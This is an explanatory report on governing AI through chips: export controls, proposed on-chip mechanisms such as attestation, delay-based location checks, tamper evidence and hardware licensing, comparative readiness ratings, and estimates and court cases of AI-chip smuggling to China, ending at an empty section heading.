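# Can AI Be Governed Through Chips? The Evidence So Far

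## What governing AI through chips means

Governing AI through chips means applying rules to the processors that train and run AI models. These AI chips are data-centre processors made for that work, such as Nvidia's H100. A government can control who buys them. It can also ask for functions that report or restrict how the owner uses a chip. These functions can be in the chip itself, in its package or in its firmware (the low-level software that the maker supplies with the hardware). They are called on-chip mechanisms, and are known in much of the literature as "hardware-enabled mechanisms".

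A mechanism can govern AI only as part of a regime, in which people also write the rules, check what the chips report and respond to violations. This distinction matters for reading the evidence because engineers mostly test building blocks. A building block is one function that a regime would need, such as proving which chip is responding. It can work without a regime, and so can a deployed feature, which is a function already running on customers' chips, whatever purpose its maker intended.

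### Why regulators look at chips

Training a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do, takes a lot of hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 H100 chips, and reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade.

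*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for regulating this input, which the field calls compute, because of four properties. Compute is detectable because thousands of chips in one large data centre draw a lot of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, whereas a dataset or an algorithm can go anywhere once copied. It is quantifiable because people can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, its supply is concentrated in a few firms. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC in Taiwan dominates fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced factories need. A rule aimed at high-end AI chips would also leave nearly all other electronics alone, since these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced (one in 400,000) as of 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

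These properties may not last. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing their own chips. And if developers learn to train well across many small sites, training a large model will no longer require a large data center.

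### Control over the sale, control after the sale

Most of the chip governance in force is export control, which restricts who may buy chips. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Further rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026). *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* (eTeknix) reports that they require a licence for sending advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. All these rules work mainly at the point of sale, where the exporter checks the buyer against an official list of barred organisations before shipping. CNAS wrote in 2024 that neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has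 a reliable way of knowing who holds the chip afterwards or what it is being used for. This leaves room for diversion, in which an exported chip goes to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Investigators can take years to uncover a shell company that took hours or days and a few thousand dollars to set up.

On-chip mechanisms would allow governance to continue after a chip is sold. The proposals differ considerably in their engineering, but together they include four functions.

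A chip would identify itself, so that a register entry recording its sale to a company could be matched to that chip. The other functions depend on this one, because a report of a chip's location or workload is of little use if another device could have sent it.

The usual proposal for locating a chip is delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, would send the chip a challenge and time the signed reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. CNAS had in mind confirming only that a chip is not in China, without learning which building it is in.

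The chip would report its workload: how many operations it has performed, whether it was training a model or running one, and, in the more ambitious versions, which data was used for training. Governments have already written rules based on operation counts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

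Lastly, some proposals would have the chip restrict its own use. Under offline licensing, the owner loads a digitally signed permit for a fixed amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one. Another proposal caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, so a buyer could run smaller jobs but could not join the chips into a cluster for frontier training. Some designs, including FlexHEG, go further and put a separate guard processor between the chip and everything it connects to.

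### The parts that the proposals share

Underneath these functions lie a handful of components, most of them ordinary in computer security.

The device key is a secret number that is meant to be stored in only one chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. A certificate is the maker's signed statement that the public key belongs to one of its genuine devices. Certificates form a chain that ends at a root certificate. For the root-of-trust chips that sit outside the main processor in its products, Nvidia (2025) specifies a chain that ends at its own root certificate and does not support anyone else's. This is convenient for customers, but it might be an obstacle for a foreign government asked to rely on the scheme in a treaty, because it would depend on an American company to vouch that a device is genuine.

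A root of trust is a small piece of hardware that nobody is supposed to be able to alter after manufacture, so trust in the rest of the system is based on it. When an Nvidia data-centre chip starts up, its root of trust and a procedure called secure boot check that the firmware carries Nvidia's signature. Only signed firmware runs, and the hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper. (The H100 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, of the Hopper generation; Blackwell is the next generation.) The signature requirement would keep an owner from loading a version of the firmware with the governance functions removed.

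Attestation uses these pieces to produce a signed statement of a chip's identity and the firmware it runs, which a remote party can check. Suppose a hospital rents a server and wants to confirm, before sending any patient records, that the GPU is real and runs proper firmware. The hospital's software asks the chip for a report. The chip returns measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, signed with its key. The software checks the signature against the certificate, follows the certificate back to Nvidia, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. In Nvidia's confidential mode, programs run on the GPU only after this check succeeds. The attestation doesn't show where the chip is or what model it is training, so a scheme that needs this information would have to add it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns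 for a US bill called the Chip Security Act, argues that a software update could add location.

Confidential computing uses hardware isolation to hide code and data from the machine's operator. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment. On Nvidia's chips, confidential computing works with a similar feature in the server's central processor, and encryption engines scramble the data that passes between the two. It could matter for governance because an inspector might test a secret model inside such an environment and learn only the result.

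The remaining terms concern physical tampering more than software. A tamper-evident device shows traces of physical interference that an inspector can find. On a tamper-resistant device, interference fails, is very expensive or disables the device. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper resistance as making interference too expensive for some attackers but not for all relevant ones. They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could defeat.

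### What current chips have, and what it is for

Several of these parts are already on the market. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) recounts how Nvidia brought confidential computing, previously limited to central processors, to GPUs with the Hopper generation. Hopper and Blackwell chips have the fused key, the root of trust, the signed firmware and attestation, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation procedure for a single chip as identical on both. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, data moves between the GPUs unencrypted, but on Blackwell Nvidia encrypts that traffic too. Customers can use Nvidia's online services to verify anything from a single GPU to a worldwide fleet. According to CNAS, chips from other firms, including AMD, Apple and Intel, also have many of the features that a governance scheme would need.

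Chipmakers built these features for other purposes. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the commercial reasons for confidential computing: customers worry about privacy, must comply with data-protection laws such as Europe's GDPR and the US health-records act HIPAA, and want to run valuable models on machines that belong to someone else. Signed firmware protects the maker's code from alteration. In full confidential mode, Nvidia switches off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is running. According to Ansari, some designs for workload reporting would read those same counters. Customers also have to turn confidential computing on, and they can skip attestation if they don't want it. A regulator could hardly leave either choice to the customer it was inspecting.

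### The owner as the attacker

Ordinary chip security protects the owner from thieves and malicious software, so the owner willingly installs updates, runs checks and locks the server room. A governance mechanism has to work even if the owner wants it to fail, and the owner has physical possession of the chip and as much time and privacy as tampering requires. As O'Gara and colleagues write, "the users themselves could be attackers." Much of the uncertainty about chip governance comes from this possibility.

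Confidential computing is the closest existing parallel, since it already treats the machine's operator as a potential attacker, but the incentives are different. A cloud company that broke into its customers' workloads would risk its business, and a customer who distrusts an attestation report can take the work elsewhere. Under an export rule or a treaty, the owner and the user may be the same organisation, which gains unrestricted use of its own hardware if it defeats the mechanism. The physical protection is also limited. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the wiring between chip and server, among the threats that Nvidia set out to stop, but they place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. That is reasonable for a rented server in a guarded building, but it excludes the attacker who matters most for governance, an owner able to mount a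 sophisticated attack on its own chips.

Advocates often point to everyday precedents. CNAS mentions the iPhone's security hardware, which blocks unauthorised apps; Google's remote checks on the chips in its own data centres; and the security modules that stop cheating in multiplayer games. The phone and the games are the better comparisons, because their hardware constrains the person who owns it. But games companies face teenagers and small-time sellers of cheats, who have far fewer resources than a state laboratory with an electron microscope. The precedents show that such functions can exist in mass-market products, but they are weak evidence of how long one would withstand a determined and well-funded owner.

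Owners rework hardware on an industrial scale when it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. A subtler attack would be to copy the device key. Anyone who has the key can sign false reports as that chip from any computer, and the certificate will still pass verification. How hard an owner would try to tamper with a chip depends on the setting, particularly on whether the owner minds getting caught.

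### Where the idea came from

The best-known precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telecommunications that the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for government agencies to listen in once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. Nvidia cites Clipper in arguing against kill switches and back doors, and says there is no such thing as a good secret back door. Most proposals for AI chips do not involve a secret back door, since the owner would know what the chip reports. But an intruder could still try to take over a function that lets an outside party switch off a chip, even if the owner knows the function is there.

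The version for AI chips developed around export controls. When the Commerce Department revised its rules in October 2023, it asked for ideas for hardware that would limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt from the controls. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the main early statement of the idea, followed in January. It argues that export controls must be broad to work, which hurts American firms and pushes foreign ones to do without American parts, and that smugglers evade them anyway. If the chips themselves enforced the rules, a government could aim the rules at particular users and uses and revise them by software update. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware and, where the rules required one,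 its operating licence were up to date. Owners could also use the chip to prove claims about their training runs without handing over code or data.

CNAS acknowledged that commercial versions of these features would not typically stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It therefore recommended a staged rollout, starting with licences delivered as firmware updates, then tamper-evident hardware backed by occasional inspections, and only later full tamper-proofing. It also wanted a way to track who owns each chip, which changes to the chip itself cannot provide. CNAS forecast, before anyone had done the engineering, that leading firms could close the technical gaps in 18 months to four years.

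More than two years later, in April 2026, Ansari judged that the international proposals still depended on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Even so, on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI hardware would have to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. So companies and legislators are starting to rely on evidence from chips before the engineering is finished. Which parts have people shown to work, and against what sort of owner? And are those parts enough for a working regime?

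## What a demonstration would have to show

"It works" is an incomplete claim about an on-chip mechanism. Suppose engineers show a chip answering a landmark server within a few milliseconds. They have shown that timed replies are possible on that chip when its owner cooperates. A customs officer would still want to know how many smuggled chips the system would miss, and an honest cloud company would want to know how often it would face a false accusation. Anyone judging such a claim can ask five questions:

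1. What exactly does the mechanism report or restrict? "Locating" a chip could mean naming its country or its building.
2. Who would try to defeat it, and with what skills, money and access?
3. How often may it miss a violation, and how often may it raise an alarm over an owner who has done nothing wrong?
4. What share of the relevant chips does it cover, counting those sold before it existed?
5. Who acts on an alarm, how quickly and with what powers?

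Coverage is easy to overlook because a test on one chip can't measure it. If a mechanism catches 99% of violations on new chips but a country still has a large stock of old ones, a violator will use the old ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole regimes. They divide verification into four checks: that owners describe their large-scale computing accurately, that the described work follows the rules, that known clusters do no other large-scale work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. A rational violator will exploit whichever check is most likely to miss the violation, so the regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest check.

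The less reliable an alarm is, the milder the response to it has to be. Baker and colleagues list steps an inspecting body could take when its findings are ambiguous, from asking for clarification and investigating a particular site to demanding that a cluster pause temporarily or imposing partial penalties. If a mechanism often raises false alarms, its alarms can justify only the milder steps. A mechanism that automatically switches off a chip skips all of these steps, so it needs a much lower rate of false alarms than one that alerts an inspector.

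### Who is trying to defeat it

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including a company that merely wants to avoid a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and says the defences a mechanism needs depend on the setting. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners have little reason to interfere, and the mechanism mostly has to cope with errors and half-hearted attempts to get around it. A covertly adversarial owner wants to cheat but would lose something if caught, such as its supply of new chips or its standing under a treaty. An openly adversarial owner doesn't mind being caught; for example, someone who has bought smuggled chips in a country that inspectors cannot enter can break every seal on them without consequence.

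Ansari sorts adversaries by what they can do. Commercial actors want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties, and they would mostly attack software, for example by altering firmware where secure boot is weak or by rearranging a job so that a monitoring program misclassifies it. Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle handle these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries could add physical attacks on selected chips, such as inferring a key from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage as it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its circuits, but this is slow work done one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for thousands of chips, even for a state. Ansari sees a greater danger in states inserting a back door during design, packaging or manufacture, because it would reach an entire production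 run.

CNAS's settings describe how much an owner fears discovery, while Ansari's tiers describe what the owner is able to do, so a claim about a mechanism should specify both. A state that has signed a treaty may have the best laboratories in the world but worry about leaving signs of tampering, while a smuggler's customer may have much poorer equipment and no such worry. A test designed for one of them provides little evidence about the other.

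### How many tests, and how many alarms

Suppose testers attempt *n* violations and the mechanism catches every one. It may still have a substantial miss rate, since even a system that misses one attempt in twenty will often catch ten in a row. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

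*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Ten perfect trials therefore leave room for a miss rate of up to 26%. A hundred bring the bound down to about 3%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%. (For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.)

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the violations the mechanism will meet in use. Running one attack 299 times on one chip satisfies neither condition. A real adversary also searches for an attack that succeeds and then repeats it, rather than choosing attacks at random. A clean record in ordinary trials is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and someone also has to look for attacks the trials left out.

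Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a regime checks many chips. If it checks a million chips every week and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms a week, or 52,000 a year. A regime could have to check more than a million, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Now suppose that smugglers have diverted 100 of the million chips and that the weekly check catches 95 of them. Inspectors would receive about 1,095 alarms that week, of which fewer than one in eleven would be real.

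A regulator could require two failures in consecutive weeks before it acts. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 1,000 a week to about one. But they might not be, because a slow network connection could make the same chip fail a timing test every week, causing repeated false alarms. A field trial would have to measure both how often errors occur and how often they recur on the same chip.

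### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Ansari argues that, for treaties, a demonstration should establish tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA cannot physically prevent a state from diverting nuclear material, so it relies on detection. It keeps accounts of declared material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. The equivalent aim for chips would be to ensure that a state leaves evidence when it attacks its own hardware, perhaps in a cross-section of the chip or as a mismatch with a register. Ansari would still want enough physical protection to make cheating more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state attackers.

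The formula for perfect trials shows why tamper evidence could work. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1% of its chips, and inspectors choose chips at random and always recognise tampering. Inspecting 299 chips gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, and the required sample is about the same whether the owner has 50,000 chips or 500,000. If the inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips, they need to inspect about 600. An owner that had to alter thousands of chips to use them in a forbidden training run would be taking a considerable risk of detection.

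But the calculation fails if one flaw or back door lets the owner control every chip without touching any of them. It also fails if nobody can inspect the chips, which is usually the case after smuggling. Ansari points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so border detectors will not pick them up. Tamper evidence therefore suits a treaty with inspections much better than an export control that has to keep working after a chip disappears.

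The FlexHEG proposals call for enforcement built into the chip as well as evidence of tampering. Ansari describes a guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes its secrets when it detects an intrusion and can permanently disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe the threat behind such a demand in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assume that the most capable states possess the chips and might spend billions of dollars on defeating the controls. Against that adversary, they want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. In their view, tamper evidence helps to detect violators but does not stop them, so it must be combined with enforcement.

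Much of this dispute depends on how quickly inspectors would find tampering. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of chips over multiple months, so inspectors who came monthly might interrupt a forbidden training run, while those who came yearly might find the broken seals only after the model was finished. By then, nobody could reliably confiscate every copy, and a state that expected a decisive advantage might accept being caught. If inspections are frequent and other states would respond quickly, tamper evidence seems to be the right test for a treaty. Without those conditions, the FlexHEG standard is hard to avoid. Even its proponents concede, in a passage that Ansari quotes, that "early versions may need to compromise on security."

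### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a mechanism works can be ranked from weakest to strongest: a design on paper, a simulation, a laboratory prototype, an independent attempt to defeat it, a field trial and a measured effect on behaviour.

A design on paper lets other engineers look for reasons the idea would fail. One proposal for off-switches scattered across a chip is detailed enough to specify the number of transistors in each, but Ansari notes that nobody has fabricated it. A simulation then tests the logic under conditions the designer chose. It can show that a protocol would catch a certain kind of cheating, but it cannot reveal an attack the designer didn't think to include.

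A laboratory prototype can show whether the function runs on real hardware and how much it slows the chip down, but its operator is cooperative. In an independent hostile test, people with no stake in the hardware's success try to break it. To inform governance, the test should give them the same access to the chip as an owner has. The attackers' budget matters too, since a failed attempt by two graduate students doesn't show that a state laboratory would fail. CNAS suggested starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security hardware of today's AI chips.

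A field trial adds ordinary networks, broken equipment and staff who make mistakes. It is the best source for the false-alarm rate, and it shows whether anyone follows up on the alarms. But volunteers are unlikely to cheat, so a trial that relies on them cannot give a realistic miss rate.

The last rung, a measured effect on behaviour, requires evidence that owners acted differently because of the mechanism, for instance that fewer chips went missing than would have without it. This is difficult to establish because successful smugglers do not appear in the records, and prices and export rules may change at the same time. Introducing the mechanism for some customers or regions earlier than for others could provide a comparison, but smugglers might move to those who don't have it yet, which would make the mechanism look more effective than it was.

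A mechanism need not go through these stages in order. A company can install a feature on thousands of customers' chips before anyone independent has attacked it as an owner would. Baker and colleagues propose running pilot programmes first, then the hardest hostile tests, and only then moving to mass adoption, because the organisations able to mount such attacks, such as intelligence agencies, have limited time. This is a reasonable order for development, but a successful pilot does not show whether the mechanism would withstand a hostile test.

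### Where 20 mechanisms stand

Ansari's taxonomy is the broadest survey of readiness. It covers 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement), many of which need no governance function on the chip. The four readiness levels adapt the nine-point "technology readiness" scale that engineers use to track a technology from basic idea to working product.

| Level | Definition | Mechanisms |
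|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (points 7–9) | Functional prototypes or production systems exist | Cloud providers' usage records; workload classification with cooperative users; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing based on developers' reports |
| Near-term (4–6) | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; software-based location checks; chip registers; attestation with commercial hardware; external limits on cluster networking; controls on chipmaking supplies |
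| Requires R&D (2–3) | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; attestation of workloads; cryptographic proof of training; FlexHEG records; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative (1) | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; networking limits built into chips; remote disablement that states would accept politically |

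Six of the mechanisms appear at two levels because each has an easier and a harder version. This makes 26 entries: eight currently deployable, seven near-term, eight that require R&D and three speculative. None of the eight deployable entries needs a new function on the chip.

A mechanism can rank high on this scale but low on the ladder of evidence. The "currently deployable" level requires a working prototype or product, but no test against people trying to defeat it. Workload classifiers, for example, reach that level because they are 95% accurate with cooperative users, although nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their work. Power monitoring has the same rating, though Ansari found no published study of how often it mistakes other computing for AI training. One researcher assigned the ratings from the published literature, without a panel of experts, and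 secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies could be more advanced.

Ansari then rates how well each mechanism suits four situations: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own inspectors, and self-regulation by industry. Domestic regulators can do a lot with cloud records and identity checks because they have legal authority over the companies. Two rival states need evidence that does not depend on trust, such as chip locations and attestation. The multilateral treaty has the hardest requirements, and Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms it most needs are the least mature. Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG records and off-switches all fit a treaty well but still require R&D.

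This finding has exceptions. Physical inspection, power monitoring, chip registers and controls on chipmaking supplies also rate highly for treaties, and Ansari puts all of them in the top two levels. These methods most resemble IAEA practice. They can help to establish how many chips a country has, where they are and roughly how much electricity they draw, but they cannot show in any detail what the chips are computing. The gap is therefore narrower than the headline finding suggests, but it lies where a treaty on AI training would need evidence most. Ansari also makes the domestic tools sound a little more ready than they are, because one of those recommended, attestation of workloads, still requires R&D according to the taxonomy itself.

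### Why the ratings disagree

Other assessments can look more optimistic. Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate each mechanism's feasibility as High, Medium or Low and estimate how long it would take to design and implement. Baker and colleagues describe strengths and weaknesses in words, without such a scale.

| Building block | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
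|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term | High, under 1 year | Inspectors could check random samples; chips already sold are a challenge |
| Delay-based location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance | High, 2–4 years | Prefer to follow chips by inspection |
| Trusted execution environment | Requires R&D for attesting workloads | Medium, 1–4 years | Useful, but current versions are probably hackable |
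| Tamper-evident chips | The right standard against states; no separate rating | High, 1–5 years | The minimum for relying on secure boot |
| Tamper-proof chips | Not necessary in an absolute form; no separate rating | Medium, 1–5 years | Helpful but not required; major technical challenges |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years | Promising as a separate device; strongest versions need redesigned hardware |

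Part of the disagreement arises because the scales measure different things. For Scher and Thiergart, High means they know of no major technical hurdle. Medium means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Ansari's scale measures how far published work has progressed. A mechanism can therefore be Medium on the first scale and still lack a working prototype on the second.

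The ratings differ most for tamper-proof chips, and the scales explain only some of the difference. Nobody in this group thinks that current chips would keep out a determined state. Scher and Thiergart say that existing chips are likely insecure against such an attacker, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the next generation will be robust either. They disagree about what a concentrated effort would achieve. Scher and Thiergart's Medium rating implies that a moderately large team could solve the remaining problems fairly soon. Baker and colleagues give more weight to past failures in security hardware and the difficulty of trusting a rival's supply chain. They also see a political problem, since a chip that locks itself when its owner breaks the rules gives somebody power over the owner's computing.

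The proposed response is to make the regime less dependent on tamper-proof chips. The on-chip approach needs secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, backed by random inspections. The regime would also use separate monitoring devices, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, so that it could survive a failure of the chips. Only a hostile test of a finished tamper-proof chip could show how well the protection works. The Medium rating is a forecast that engineers can build such a chip, and it sits on the lowest rung of the ladder.

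In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess whole agreements rather than their parts. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, even if developers can spread training over many small data centres and the rules might have to cover secret military work. Their conclusion doesn't depend on a tamper-proof AI chip, so it is compatible with Baker and colleagues' doubts about the chips themselves. One scheme they describe would install special verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run the sensitive comparisons.

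### A precedent from nuclear verification

Arms-control specialists have had to test equipment that both sides must trust. To confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal how the warhead is built. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, keeps it hidden and shows only pass or fail. The host has to believe that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector that the host hasn't rigged it to pass everything.

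Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Their specialists developed an information barrier jointly, so neither side had to accept a device from the other that it couldn't inspect. In June 2009 they rehearsed an inspection of warhead dismantlement in Norway. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear state, and British specialists played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The two governments reported on the work to the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

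Two friendly governments took about two years to reach a rehearsal with a mock weapon. As evidence, this was a small field trial whose participants wanted it to succeed. It provided experience of the steps that a host and an inspector both have to accept, from designing the device to using it on site. It did not show that the device would withstand a hostile state's attempt to rig it.

Baker and colleagues propose much the same approach for monitoring devices in AI data centres. Both sides would agree on one simple design, preferably open to public scrutiny, then scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. AI chips are much harder to check this way. Each has tens of billions of transistors, and its design is a trade secret. In a treaty between the United States and China, one side would probably also have to trust a chip designed by the other side's companies.

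## How well chip controls work without on-chip features

The US government already licenses chip exports, exporters vet their buyers, inspectors visit some data centres, and prosecutors charge suspected smugglers. How much an on-chip mechanism would add depends on how many restricted chips get past these checks, and on whether the checks leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have.

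### How many chips get through

The most quoted estimate is that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist. They simulated two smuggling routes many times, varying their guesses for the unknown quantities. On one route, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries and re-export them. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk from server makers or chipmakers, and send some of the chips to China. The estimate is the median result, but anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips was plausible. Grunewald and Fist present it as an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of confirmed ones.

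US officials gave a much lower estimate in July 2025, when they said about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. The figure comes from Bloomberg reporting relayed in RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which doesn't explain how officials made the estimate.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a newer and larger estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. On the export side, its researchers listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up for unnoticed smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each handles. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the second gave 700,000.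 The combined estimate was 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | To mid-2025 | About 25,000 chips | None given |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

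The last three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from the same source.

Much of the width of Epoch AI's interval comes from its guess at the share of smuggling that is detected. The central value is about 25%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That rate implies four smuggled chips for every one detected, while a rate of 10% implies ten. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations. Both were unproven when Epoch AI published, and its simulations allow for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

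Nvidia says chip diversion is too small to matter. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson put it at under half of one percent "in recent court cases" and called it tiny compared with China's domestic compute. The spokesperson did not say what the half percent was a share of, and court cases leave out undetected diversion. Nvidia has a point globally, since Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted compute is only about 3% of all AI compute. The comparison with China's own capacity is harder to defend. The alleged cases alone would equal about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, and the median estimate would be about a third of all the compute China had. For Nvidia to be right, most of the allegations would have to be false, or China would need far more domestic compute than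 Epoch AI believes.

### The routes C4ADS traced

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) describes three routes by which chips reach China. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found them using Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company filings.

Universities and research institutes buy some chips directly. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. Buyers tended to include them in large orders covering many products. In one contract described in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s, a model restricted since October 2022, through a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. In an earlier search of more than 100,000 procurement documents for the New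 York Times, C4ADS (2024) identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

The second route runs through traders in Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went on to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

The third concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. C4ADS took that figure from Bloomberg and the New York Times, and itself mapped the company's opaque ownership, which may lead back to China. The figure covers everything Megaspeed imported, whether or not any of it was diverted, so it should not be added to the other two sums, which total about $15 million. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The findings are good evidence that these routes exist, but they do little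 to establish how much hardware moves through them.

### What prosecutors allege

The largest criminal case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two colleagues. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, reports that the three allegedly used forged documents to divert servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia in 2024 and 2025, and set out dummy equipment to satisfy auditors.

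The $2.5 billion usually reported for the scheme is the value of the servers that allegedly went to an intermediary company. As Epoch AI notes, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China, all from April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the intermediary's orders went on to China through brokers, so they clearly believe the amount that reached China is higher.

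A few days after the Supermicro arrests, the authorities arrested three more people who had allegedly signed false statements that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not bound for China. Other governments have brought cases too. Singapore arrested three men in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting $390 million of servers, and Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a more recent chip.

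These are all accusations, but one much smaller case on Epoch AI's list has led to a plea deal. It involves 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China through a company called Hao Global.

### The Megaspeed investigation

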